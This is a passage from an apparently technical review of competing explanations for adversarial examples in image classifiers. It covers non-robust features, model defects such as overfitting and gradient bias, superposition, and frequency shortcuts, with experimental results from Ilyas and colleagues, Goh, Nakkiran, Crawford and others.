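Ilyas and colleagues built the other two datasets to test whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each training image, they chose a target class and used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that made a standard ResNet-50 output that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class. On CIFAR-10, they limited the perturbation's $L_2$ norm to 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps, so a person sees the original picture, usually with the wrong label.

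One dataset used target classes chosen at random from all the classes. The original content of a picture therefore gave no information about its label, because a cat was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat". The other dataset used a fixed permutation that moved every class to the next one in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog".

They trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of animal photographs in nine groups:

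| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial examples, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial examples, permuted target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the nine groups, so the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to compare with chance, which is 10% for that dataset.

The 63.3% accuracy rules out the idea that the perturbations are meaningless noise that only one network responds to. Such noise might have let the new network fit its training set, but it would not have helped the network classify unperturbed photographs.

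The permuted labels make a harder test because the visible content of the images predicts the training labels perfectly but predicts the wrong class on the test set. A network that learned to call everything cat-shaped a deer would misclassify every cat, and its accuracy would fall towards zero. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from something else in the images, even though an easy, visible cue was available.

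Ilyas and colleagues also scored this network on test images whose labels they had moved to the next class. It matched those labels 16.2% of the time, so it had learned the visible cue to some extent but relied more on the perturbations. The result reversed when they built the permuted dataset with an adversarially trained model. A network trained on that dataset scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the moved ones. Perturbations of the same size therefore have this effect only when they come from a model that uses non-robust features.

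Other researchers have replicated the results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters reimplemented the experiments and got the same effect, and that no attempt at replication failed. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with permuted labels on CIFAR-10.

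In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used the random-label design on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on adversarial examples beat chance on all five. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on a two-class pneumonia task. They did not use permuted labels, and results from random labels alone could have another explanation.

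### Whether robust features leak into the perturbations

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. The feature is robust because a perturbation can move it by only 0.1, which is too little to flip its sign. The labels are assigned at random, so the feature is uncorrelated with them at first. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned class in every picture, which creates a small correlation. A new network could learn this correlation and apply it to ordinary images, where the feature is ten times as strong.

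To measure the effect, Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one per class. Because these features are linear, he could prove that they are robust to perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of up to 0.25. He trained a linear classifier on these features alone, using the adversarial examples and their assigned labels, and tested it on ordinary images. With random labels, its accuracy was 23.5%, well above chance. With permuted labels, its accuracy was 6.81%, below chance, as expected if the robust features indicate the wrong class.

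Goh gives these results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The 44% matches the paper's 43.7% for permuted labels on CIFAR-10. The 88% matches the paper's figure for random labels on Restricted ImageNet, but Goh tested on CIFAR-10, where the paper reports 63.3%. Leakage could therefore account for 37% of the accuracy, instead of the 27% his comparison implies. Neither percentage measures what the original network used, since a linear classifier's success shows only that the robust features were there to learn. Goh also called 23.5% a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might leak more.

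One of the paper's controls suggests the same thing. When Ilyas and colleagues built the random-label dataset with an adversarially trained model, the new network still finished training at 25.2% accuracy. An adversarially trained model relies mainly on robust features, so the new network probably learned from robust features in the perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern and said it was one of their main reasons for building the permuted-label dataset. There, a small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, so any leakage is too weak to outweigh the misleading visible content. Goh agreed that the permuted-label result is stronger evidence and found it plausible that non-robust features account for most of that accuracy. The case for useful non-robust features therefore rests more on the 43.7% and Crawford and colleagues' 33.4% than on the higher figures for random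 labels. The medical results are open to Goh's objection, so an unknown part of their accuracy may come from robust features.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images with the first network's wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test set correctly.

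In a second experiment he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then recognised 91% of real digits.

Wallace explains the results as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. The first network's mistakes reveal which features it responds to. If it labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network trained on that label can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. Wallace regards the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of this, with adversarial examples as another way to transfer what the first network learned.

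He added a small example with no real pattern to learn. He assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a network to memorise them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Distillation can therefore copy a decision boundary that reflects no useful feature.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that feature distillation is exactly what they had proposed. The new networks learned even when their architecture differed from the first network's, so they could not have recovered its weights. If the first network's perturbations had contained only features that generalize poorly, the new networks would have generalized poorly too. They also argued that a few points can determine a classifier in a simple problem but not a deep network, and cited a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18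 from its outputs on random noise.

This reply is convincing on the main point. In the square experiment, Wallace scored the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues scored their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs that neither network had trained on, where copying memorised quirks would not help. Wallace's second network also learned from the first through the labels, which the first had assigned. Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels at random or by a fixed rule, so anything the new network learned from the first must have come through the changes to the pixels. Wallace's result does show that learning from apparently mislabelled images is not, by itself, a sign of non-robust features. That inference requires both the perturbations and the permuted labels.

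### Why adversarial examples transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that flips them for one network should flip them for others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the permuted-label dataset they had built with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. These examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the perturbations.

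Five architectures are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) deliberately made adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and found that a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images from them, which further supports the theory.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

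Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case that they could analyse exactly. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It implicitly measures distance from a class mean by

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

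the Mahalanobis distance, in which a step counts for more in a direction where the data vary little. The attacker's limit uses ordinary Euclidean distance. A step can be short by the attacker's measure and long by the classifier's, and such steps are what make the classifier vulnerable.

In a simple example, a classifier receives two independent inputs. The first has class means of $\pm1$ and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the correct class 84% of the time. The second has class means of only $\pm0.1$ but a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. The best classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40. An attacker who shifts the second input by 0.2 toward the wrong class swaps its class means, and its accuracy drops to 2%. The same shift lowers the first input's accuracy only from 84% to 79%.

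The paper proves that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data spread equally in all directions, since the two distances then agree up to scale. It also shows what adversarial training does in a slightly simplified version of the problem. For small perturbation limits, the robust classifier behaves as if the covariance matrix were

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

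where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the limit. In the example with two inputs, $1/\lambda=0.01$ would reduce the weight of the second from 40 to about 6 and leave the first almost unchanged. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier rely less on a highly predictive input because that input is fragile under a distance that people chose. For this reason Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon".

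### What a non-robust feature might look like

None of these experiments shows what the non-robust features are. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them among linear features of the form $f(x)=a^\top x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $a$ is a list of pixel weights and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ scales the result to unit variance. For these, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

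$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term is ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most an attacker can subtract from it. Here $\|a\|_*$ is the dual norm, which for an $L_\infty$ limit is the sum of the absolute weights. For the earlier example of the average of 3,072 pixels, the formula again gives $0.94-1.88=-0.94$.

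Goh applied this to the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data, which are patterns ordered by how strongly they vary across the images. The high-frequency patterns were less robust and less useful than the others. No single pattern was both clearly useful and non-robust, so he combined patterns to make features with both properties.

Goh's first construction adds up all the patterns below a chosen level of robustness, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Together these weak cues form a useful feature that a small perturbation can flip, much as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Goh thought this construction came closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

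The other construction mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The mixture is useful because of the robust part, but an attacker can flip it through the fragile part. It therefore meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the fragile part does not help predict the label. Goh called such features contaminated and regarded them as a flaw in the definition.

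Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition admits contaminated features, which mix a robust, useful part with a useless one, but argued that such features cannot explain their experimental result. An attack on a contaminated feature changes only the useless part. In the permuted-label dataset, the robust part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on that dataset would learn to associate it with the wrong label. Such a network would fail on the ordinary test set, but the one in the experiment reached 43.7% accuracy. The experiment thus supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. Goh left as an open problem a definition that distinguishes contaminated features from those whose useful part is itself non-robust.

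### What the researchers do not claim

Ilyas and colleagues say in the paper that other causes may also contribute, although its title suggests that adversarial examples are never bugs. Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. They accept that overfitting and high dimensionality can produce adversarial examples, and that Nakkiran's examples are of this kind. They claim that fixing such faults would not be enough, because a network that uses useful non-robust features would still be vulnerable.

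They also do not claim that the dataset alone causes adversarial examples. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that some networks never learn, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn them. The robust dataset shows that changing the data can make a network more robust, but the architecture and the training method may also matter.

"Useful" also has a limited meaning here, since the main experiments measure usefulness by training classifiers on labelled images and testing them on images from the same source. Ilyas and colleagues then tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where networks trained on the two kinds of mislabelled data still reached accuracies of 44% and 55%. However, CIFAR-10.1 closely imitates the original test set, and Li and colleagues (2023) have since disputed that the features remain useful under other training objectives.

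## The view that adversarial examples are defects of the trained model

Ilyas and colleagues showed that some adversarial examples contain features that help classify new photographs. The opposing view is based on cases where a robust classifier exists for the data but standard training finds a fragile one. If the same is true of photographs, the defect is in the network or its training, and a better method could remove it without discarding useful information.

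### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

An ordinary targeted attack follows the gradient of one network's loss towards the target class. Nakkiran suggested that this gradient has two parts. If the attack is meant to get a dog classified as a plane, one part may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks trained on the same photographs would respond to that change too. The other part exploits irregularities specific to the attacked network.

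To isolate the second part, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18 networks, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The attack on a network $f$ then minimised

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class $y$. Nakkiran measured transfer on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack, and also repeated the permuted-label experiment, in which every perturbed picture gets the label of the next class. The last two columns show how the network trained on those pictures did on ordinary test images:

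| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | Matches correct labels | Matches moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The attack was almost as effective when it avoided the features that other networks share. The limits on perturbation size were large, however, at 8/255 for $L_\infty$ and 2.5 for $L_2$. The $L_2$ limit was five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

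The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are below chance because the new networks learned the misleading visible content. These figures alone do not prove that the perturbations contained no features. The second term of the loss rewards any change that makes the other networks more likely to assign a picture to its original class. The perturbations may therefore have strengthened features of that class, which would also lower accuracy on the correct labels.

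A version with random target labels avoids this problem, because features of the original class then give no information about the label. Crawford and colleagues built one with Nakkiran's method, and a network trained on it reached 11.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples. The new network therefore learned almost nothing about the target classes from these perturbations.

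In the original experiment, the new network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content, but this preference reversed in Nakkiran's test with the ordinary $L_\infty$ attack. The network's preference therefore depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

### Vulnerability from fitting wrong labels

Nakkiran also designed a task in which a robust rule is easy to find. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier that takes the sign of the pixel sum tells black from white perfectly, even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9.

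A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels was far more fragile. Changing each pixel by 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels as well, it had to give different answers to images that differed only in their noise, so very small changes in the input had to produce large changes in its output.

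Engstrom and colleagues accepted that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, but pointed out that standard networks stay robust on the task if either label noise or overfitting is absent. The task does not show how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers arises this way.

Nakkiran argues that the task has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition, and that the formal definition used by Ilyas and colleagues is vacuous. Under that definition, a feature's usefulness depends only on images that occur in the data, but its robustness also depends on perturbed images, which may never occur there. Since any function counts as a feature, one can change a robust feature's values outside the data so that it is no longer robust but remains just as useful.

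In the black-and-white task, for example, a feature could give the correct sign when every pixel is within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and the opposite sign otherwise. This feature agrees with the robust one on every image in the data, but an attacker can flip its sign by moving one pixel slightly out of range. The same construction works for any task, so every task has useful non-robust features under the definition. Nakkiran wanted a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, rather than on the choice of classifiers.

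Engstrom and colleagues did not answer this objection directly. In reply to Goh's related criticism, they said they meant the definition to describe and predict their experiments, and that a more precise one is an important goal. The objection is weaker against the experiments themselves, because an artificial feature like the one above shows only that someone has altered the image, and a network that learned from it could not classify unaltered photographs.

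### Training that settles on fragile classifiers

Even with correct labels, training can favour fragile solutions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, is biased towards non-robust networks even when robust ones exist. The proof is for networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It considers robustness only on the training examples.

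*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) shows that when data fall into clusters, gradient flow leads to networks that classify new examples well but are vulnerable to small perturbations. Accuracy doesn't require this vulnerability, because robust networks that classify the same data correctly also exist.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) proposes that adversarial examples can arise because gradient descent tends to average the features of distinct kinds of example within a class instead of learning each one separately. Training with a label for each kind, such as ten labels on CIFAR-10 instead of two, separated the features. The paper also constructs a fragile network with perfect accuracy on the finer labels, so these labels do not guarantee robustness. They help because gradient descent happens to find a more robust solution with them.

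These theorems contrast with the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which every sufficiently accurate classifier is vulnerable. Each result holds for the kind of data it assumes, and none shows which kind photographs resemble. The robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues is also evidence against training being the only cause.

### Superposition and interference

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. Here a feature is a property that a network represents as a direction in its activations, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap and the features interfere with each other.

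The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart. One unit of any feature changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which gives the correct values. Two dimensions are enough for all three features as long as they rarely occur together.

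If an attacker adds 0.3 of the second feature and 0.3 of the third, the first reading falls from 1 to 0.7, although the attacker did not change the first feature. The other two readings are each −0.35, so the ReLU still sets them to zero. If all three features have the same strength, they cancel out, and the network's output is the same as for an empty input.

With many features, small overlaps can add up to a large effect. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the survey's lower bound implies a typical overlap of at least 0.2. An attacker can change every overlapping feature slightly so that all the changes push the target feature's reading the same way. If the features are spread as evenly as possible, an attack of a given $L_2$ size can move one reading $\sqrt{100/20}\approx 2.2$ times as far as it could if every feature had its own dimension.

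Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this link in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features, then attacked the networks with perturbations up to a tenth of the average input size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Even unlimited data would not remove this weakness, because the best possible network uses superposition when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. However, Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

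### Experiments that change superposition or robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may even be the primary cause. Their toy model squeezes 100 features $x$ into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

The weights $W$ determine the directions, and a negative bias $b$ can suppress small amounts of interference. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying sparsity. They trained 30 models on data in which the probability that a feature was present ranged from 100% down to 10%. When features are usually absent, interference seldom matters, so models learn to represent more of them.

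Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. Under a gradient-based attack, vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that each feature interfered with only one other.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to use.

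They then intervened in the other direction, training new models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these models represented fewer features per dimension. Some were also more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of the features affects robustness as well as their number.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how superposition changes with robustness, because they had no method for setting the amount of superposition in a real classifier. They compared four ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and three to resist attacks of increasing size. They also could not count the networks' features directly, since nobody knows what those features are.

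Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a substitute. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates a layer's activations by combining a few of them at a time. More superposition should make the approximation less accurate. With the same number of directions in use, the approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks, so they concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition.

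That inference is the weakest step in the argument. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but adversarial training might simplify activations in ways that have little to do with overlapping features. A second measurement fits their account better. A strong attack increased the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many interfering features, but a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

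Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a different result. They estimated an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut this number by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. In smaller networks, adversarial training increased the number up to twofold on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

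Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't. The two ResNet-18 results may therefore be compatible, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave the network less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But if the estimates are right, adversarial training can make a network more robust while superposition increases.

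### Narrow layers in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to controlling superposition in real classifiers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final step, which computes one score per class. If the layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the directions for different classes must overlap, and the researchers can read those overlaps from the weights.

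They first used an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the correct label after each attack and count only real mistakes. When the layer was narrow, attacks closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed.

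They also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With only two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. In one case, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

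According to the 2026 survey, the transformers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer was widened. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore cannot be the main reason the wider networks were vulnerable, though features may still overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

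Comparisons between network shapes also raise doubts that crowding in narrow layers is the main cause of adversarial examples. If it were, deep, narrow networks should be more vulnerable than shallow, wide ones with similar accuracy and the same number of parameters. Huang and colleagues (2022) found that they were less vulnerable. This result is not decisive, because a deep network can spread its features over more layers and need not have more superposition overall.

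### Where the two explanations overlap

Some of the evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability also fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues. Superposition is a property of the network, which makes it look like a defect, but it lets the network represent more useful features. A model that represents more features may be more vulnerable simply because an attacker has more features to change.

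Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combined the two accounts in the toy model of Gorton and Lewis. Of the 100 features, 30 were thirty times as strong as the other 70, which represented non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while standard training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. In this model, superposition falls because the non-robust features are dropped.

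The design made this outcome likely. The attacks were a tenth of the average input size, so they were several times larger than any weak feature. The model also had to reconstruct its input rather than classify it, so weak features did not help predict any label. The result shows how the two accounts can fit together, but not that they do so in image classifiers.

Gorton and Lewis also suggest why networks can learn from adversarial examples with the wrong labels. In their account, an attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with the target class, and a new network can learn from these. They did not test this idea, and it needs the further assumption that networks do not place their features at random. If the placement were random, the features that interfered with "truck" would have no connection with trucks in photographs, and learning from them would not help on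 ordinary images.

Stevinson and colleagues provide some support for that assumption. In their artificial task, they varied how strongly the inputs for different classes were correlated. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The strongest correlations produced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. In the vision transformers, related classes such as cats and dogs had overlapping directions, and this pattern was similar across training runs.

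If the data shape the overlaps in this way, there is no sharp distinction between a feature of the data and a defect of the model. The data influence which features interfere, and the network's limited number of dimensions makes the interference exploitable. Stevinson and colleagues therefore argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each represents it.

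The 98% figure also weakens transfer between networks as evidence for non-robust features, because networks trained on similar data can develop the same weaknesses. The permuted-label experiment is still better evidence. Nakkiran needed an extra term in the loss to find perturbations without useful features, so ordinary attacks evidently find useful ones much of the time.

### How often ordinary attacks rely on defects

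Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this for individual adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs, giving $\tilde f$. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and its adversarial version $x'$ with target class $y'$, they calculated

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}.$$

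The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The denominator is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' outputs as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A value near 0 means the copies' outputs barely changed, so the example is classed as an adversarial bug.

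They tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary $L_\infty$ attacks. They also tested one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The table counts a successful adversarial example as a bug if its value is below 0.10:

| Attack limit | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: bugs | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: bugs |
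|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful examples from weak attacks on the standard network were bugs. This share depends on the cutoff. At the smallest perturbation limit, a stricter cutoff of 0.01 lowers it from 64.3% to 23.1%. Adversarially trained networks followed the same pattern at larger perturbation sizes, with the share of bugs falling from 36.6% at 8/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

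Bugs may be common within 8/255 of an image, despite the 0.2% result at that limit. Nakkiran's attack, at the same limit and on the same dataset, succeeded 98.6% of the time with almost no transfer. An ordinary attack keeps lowering the loss after it has fooled the network, and a larger limit gives it room to alter features that other networks share.

The bugs were also easy to undo. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they used in training. Afterwards, 95% of the ordinary adversarial examples, made with a limit of 16/255, kept their target label. Only 4% of those made with Nakkiran's method did, and 86% went back to the correct label.

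The measure may undercount defects because it depends on transfer. If separately trained networks share a pattern of interference, an attack on that pattern transfers between them, and the measure counts the attack as a result of features of the data.

The SAM results indicate that removing bugs would help mainly against weak attacks. SAM greatly reduced the share of bugs under these attacks, but the smallest change that altered the features shared by the copies still averaged 0.013 per pixel value. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. On the house-number photographs, SAM cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%, and accuracy under attack rose from 47.7% to 64.0%. At 8/255, accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 8.3%. This agrees with the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that fixing bugs would not be enough.

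## The view that networks take frequency shortcuts

The argument over features and bugs is about whether a pattern helps to classify new images from the same source as the training data. The shortcut view also requires the pattern to keep predicting the label when conditions change.

Two researchers made this case in 2019 in a comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. People who study distribution shift already accepted that models break on new data because they have learned superficial correlations. They regarded non-robust features as one instance of this principle. On this account, an adversarial attack is a worst-case distribution shift, in which someone searches for the most damaging change.

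They pointed to Yin and colleagues' network, which reached 50% accuracy on nearly invisible high-pass photographs. Nobody had perturbed those photographs, so inconspicuous cues must occur naturally. They also cited measurements in which adversarial training made a network more tolerant of added middle- and high-frequency waves but less tolerant of low-frequency ones. On images with artificial fog, a mostly low-frequency change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. They concluded that adversarially trained models also depend on superficial statistics, though different ones.

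Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, replying that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have. They also accepted that small perturbations are a tiny part of what a model should withstand. Both sides thus accept the same experiments. Ilyas and colleagues call a cue useful because it predicts labels on the test set, while their critics call it superficial because they expect it to stop predicting elsewhere. The 50% result supports the claim that these cues predict test labels, but it does not test whether they fail elsewhere, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection.

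### Smooth functions and fine detail

A network might settle on a superficial cue because training finds simple rules first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, gave one version of this idea. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves,

$$\lambda(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i),$$

with frequencies $k_i$ from 5 to 50 cycles. The network fitted the slow waves first. It did so even when the amplitudes $A_i$ rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the order did not depend on which waves were strongest. Rahaman and colleagues called this preference spectral bias. Their explanation is that a network needs large weights to change its output quickly, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually.

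Frequency in this experiment describes the function that the network computes, specifically how quickly the output changes as the input changes. This differs from spatial frequency, which describes the picture itself, so the result does not imply that classifiers must prefer coarse shading to fine detail.

A function's frequency can be completely different from the spatial frequency of the pattern it responds to. For example, a classifier could multiply the pixels by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern and add up the results. It would respond only to the finest pattern the image can hold, but it would be a very smooth function because its output changes at a steady rate as the image changes. A classifier that switches its answer every time the average brightness rises by one step is a high-frequency function of the lowest spatial frequency. Spectral bias therefore allows a network to learn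 a fine-detail cue early, provided a smooth function can detect it.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured how the two kinds of frequency interact. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on labels whose certainty rose and fell with

$$S(X)=\alpha\big(1+\sin(2\pi f\,\langle X,V\rangle)\big),$$

where $\langle X,V\rangle$ is the amount of a chosen wave $V$ in the image $X$. They kept the function frequency $f$ fixed and varied the spatial frequency of $V$. The networks learned the fluctuation most readily when $V$ was a coarse wave.

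Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the convolutional architecture or the images. The images could be responsible because photographs differ from one another much more in their coarse waves than in their fine ones. $S$ may hardly vary across the dataset along a fine wave, which leaves the network little to learn.

A theoretical result also indicates that the data matter. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) studied fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth. They proved that, at one critical setting of the initial weights, the correlations between a network's outputs for different inputs determine what it learns quickly and what it learns slowly. Fully connected networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so any preference for coarse waves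 has to come from the images. The proof does not cover convolutional networks, which do have that information.

### Four artificial datasets

If the data set the order of learning, a dataset whose most distinctive cue is high-frequency should reverse the usual preference. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, built datasets to test this. (Shunxin Wang, the first author, is not the Wang of the 2019 filtering experiments.) They divided the spectrum of a 32-pixel image into four bands, from the lowest, $B_1$, to the highest, $B_4$. Each of four datasets singled out one band $b$ and had four classes:

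| Class | Bands in its images | Special pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $C_0$ | The three bands other than $b$ | Eight fixed diagonal frequencies |
| $C_1$ | The three bands other than $b$ | None |
| $C_2$ | All four bands | None |
| $C_3$ | Only $b$ | None |

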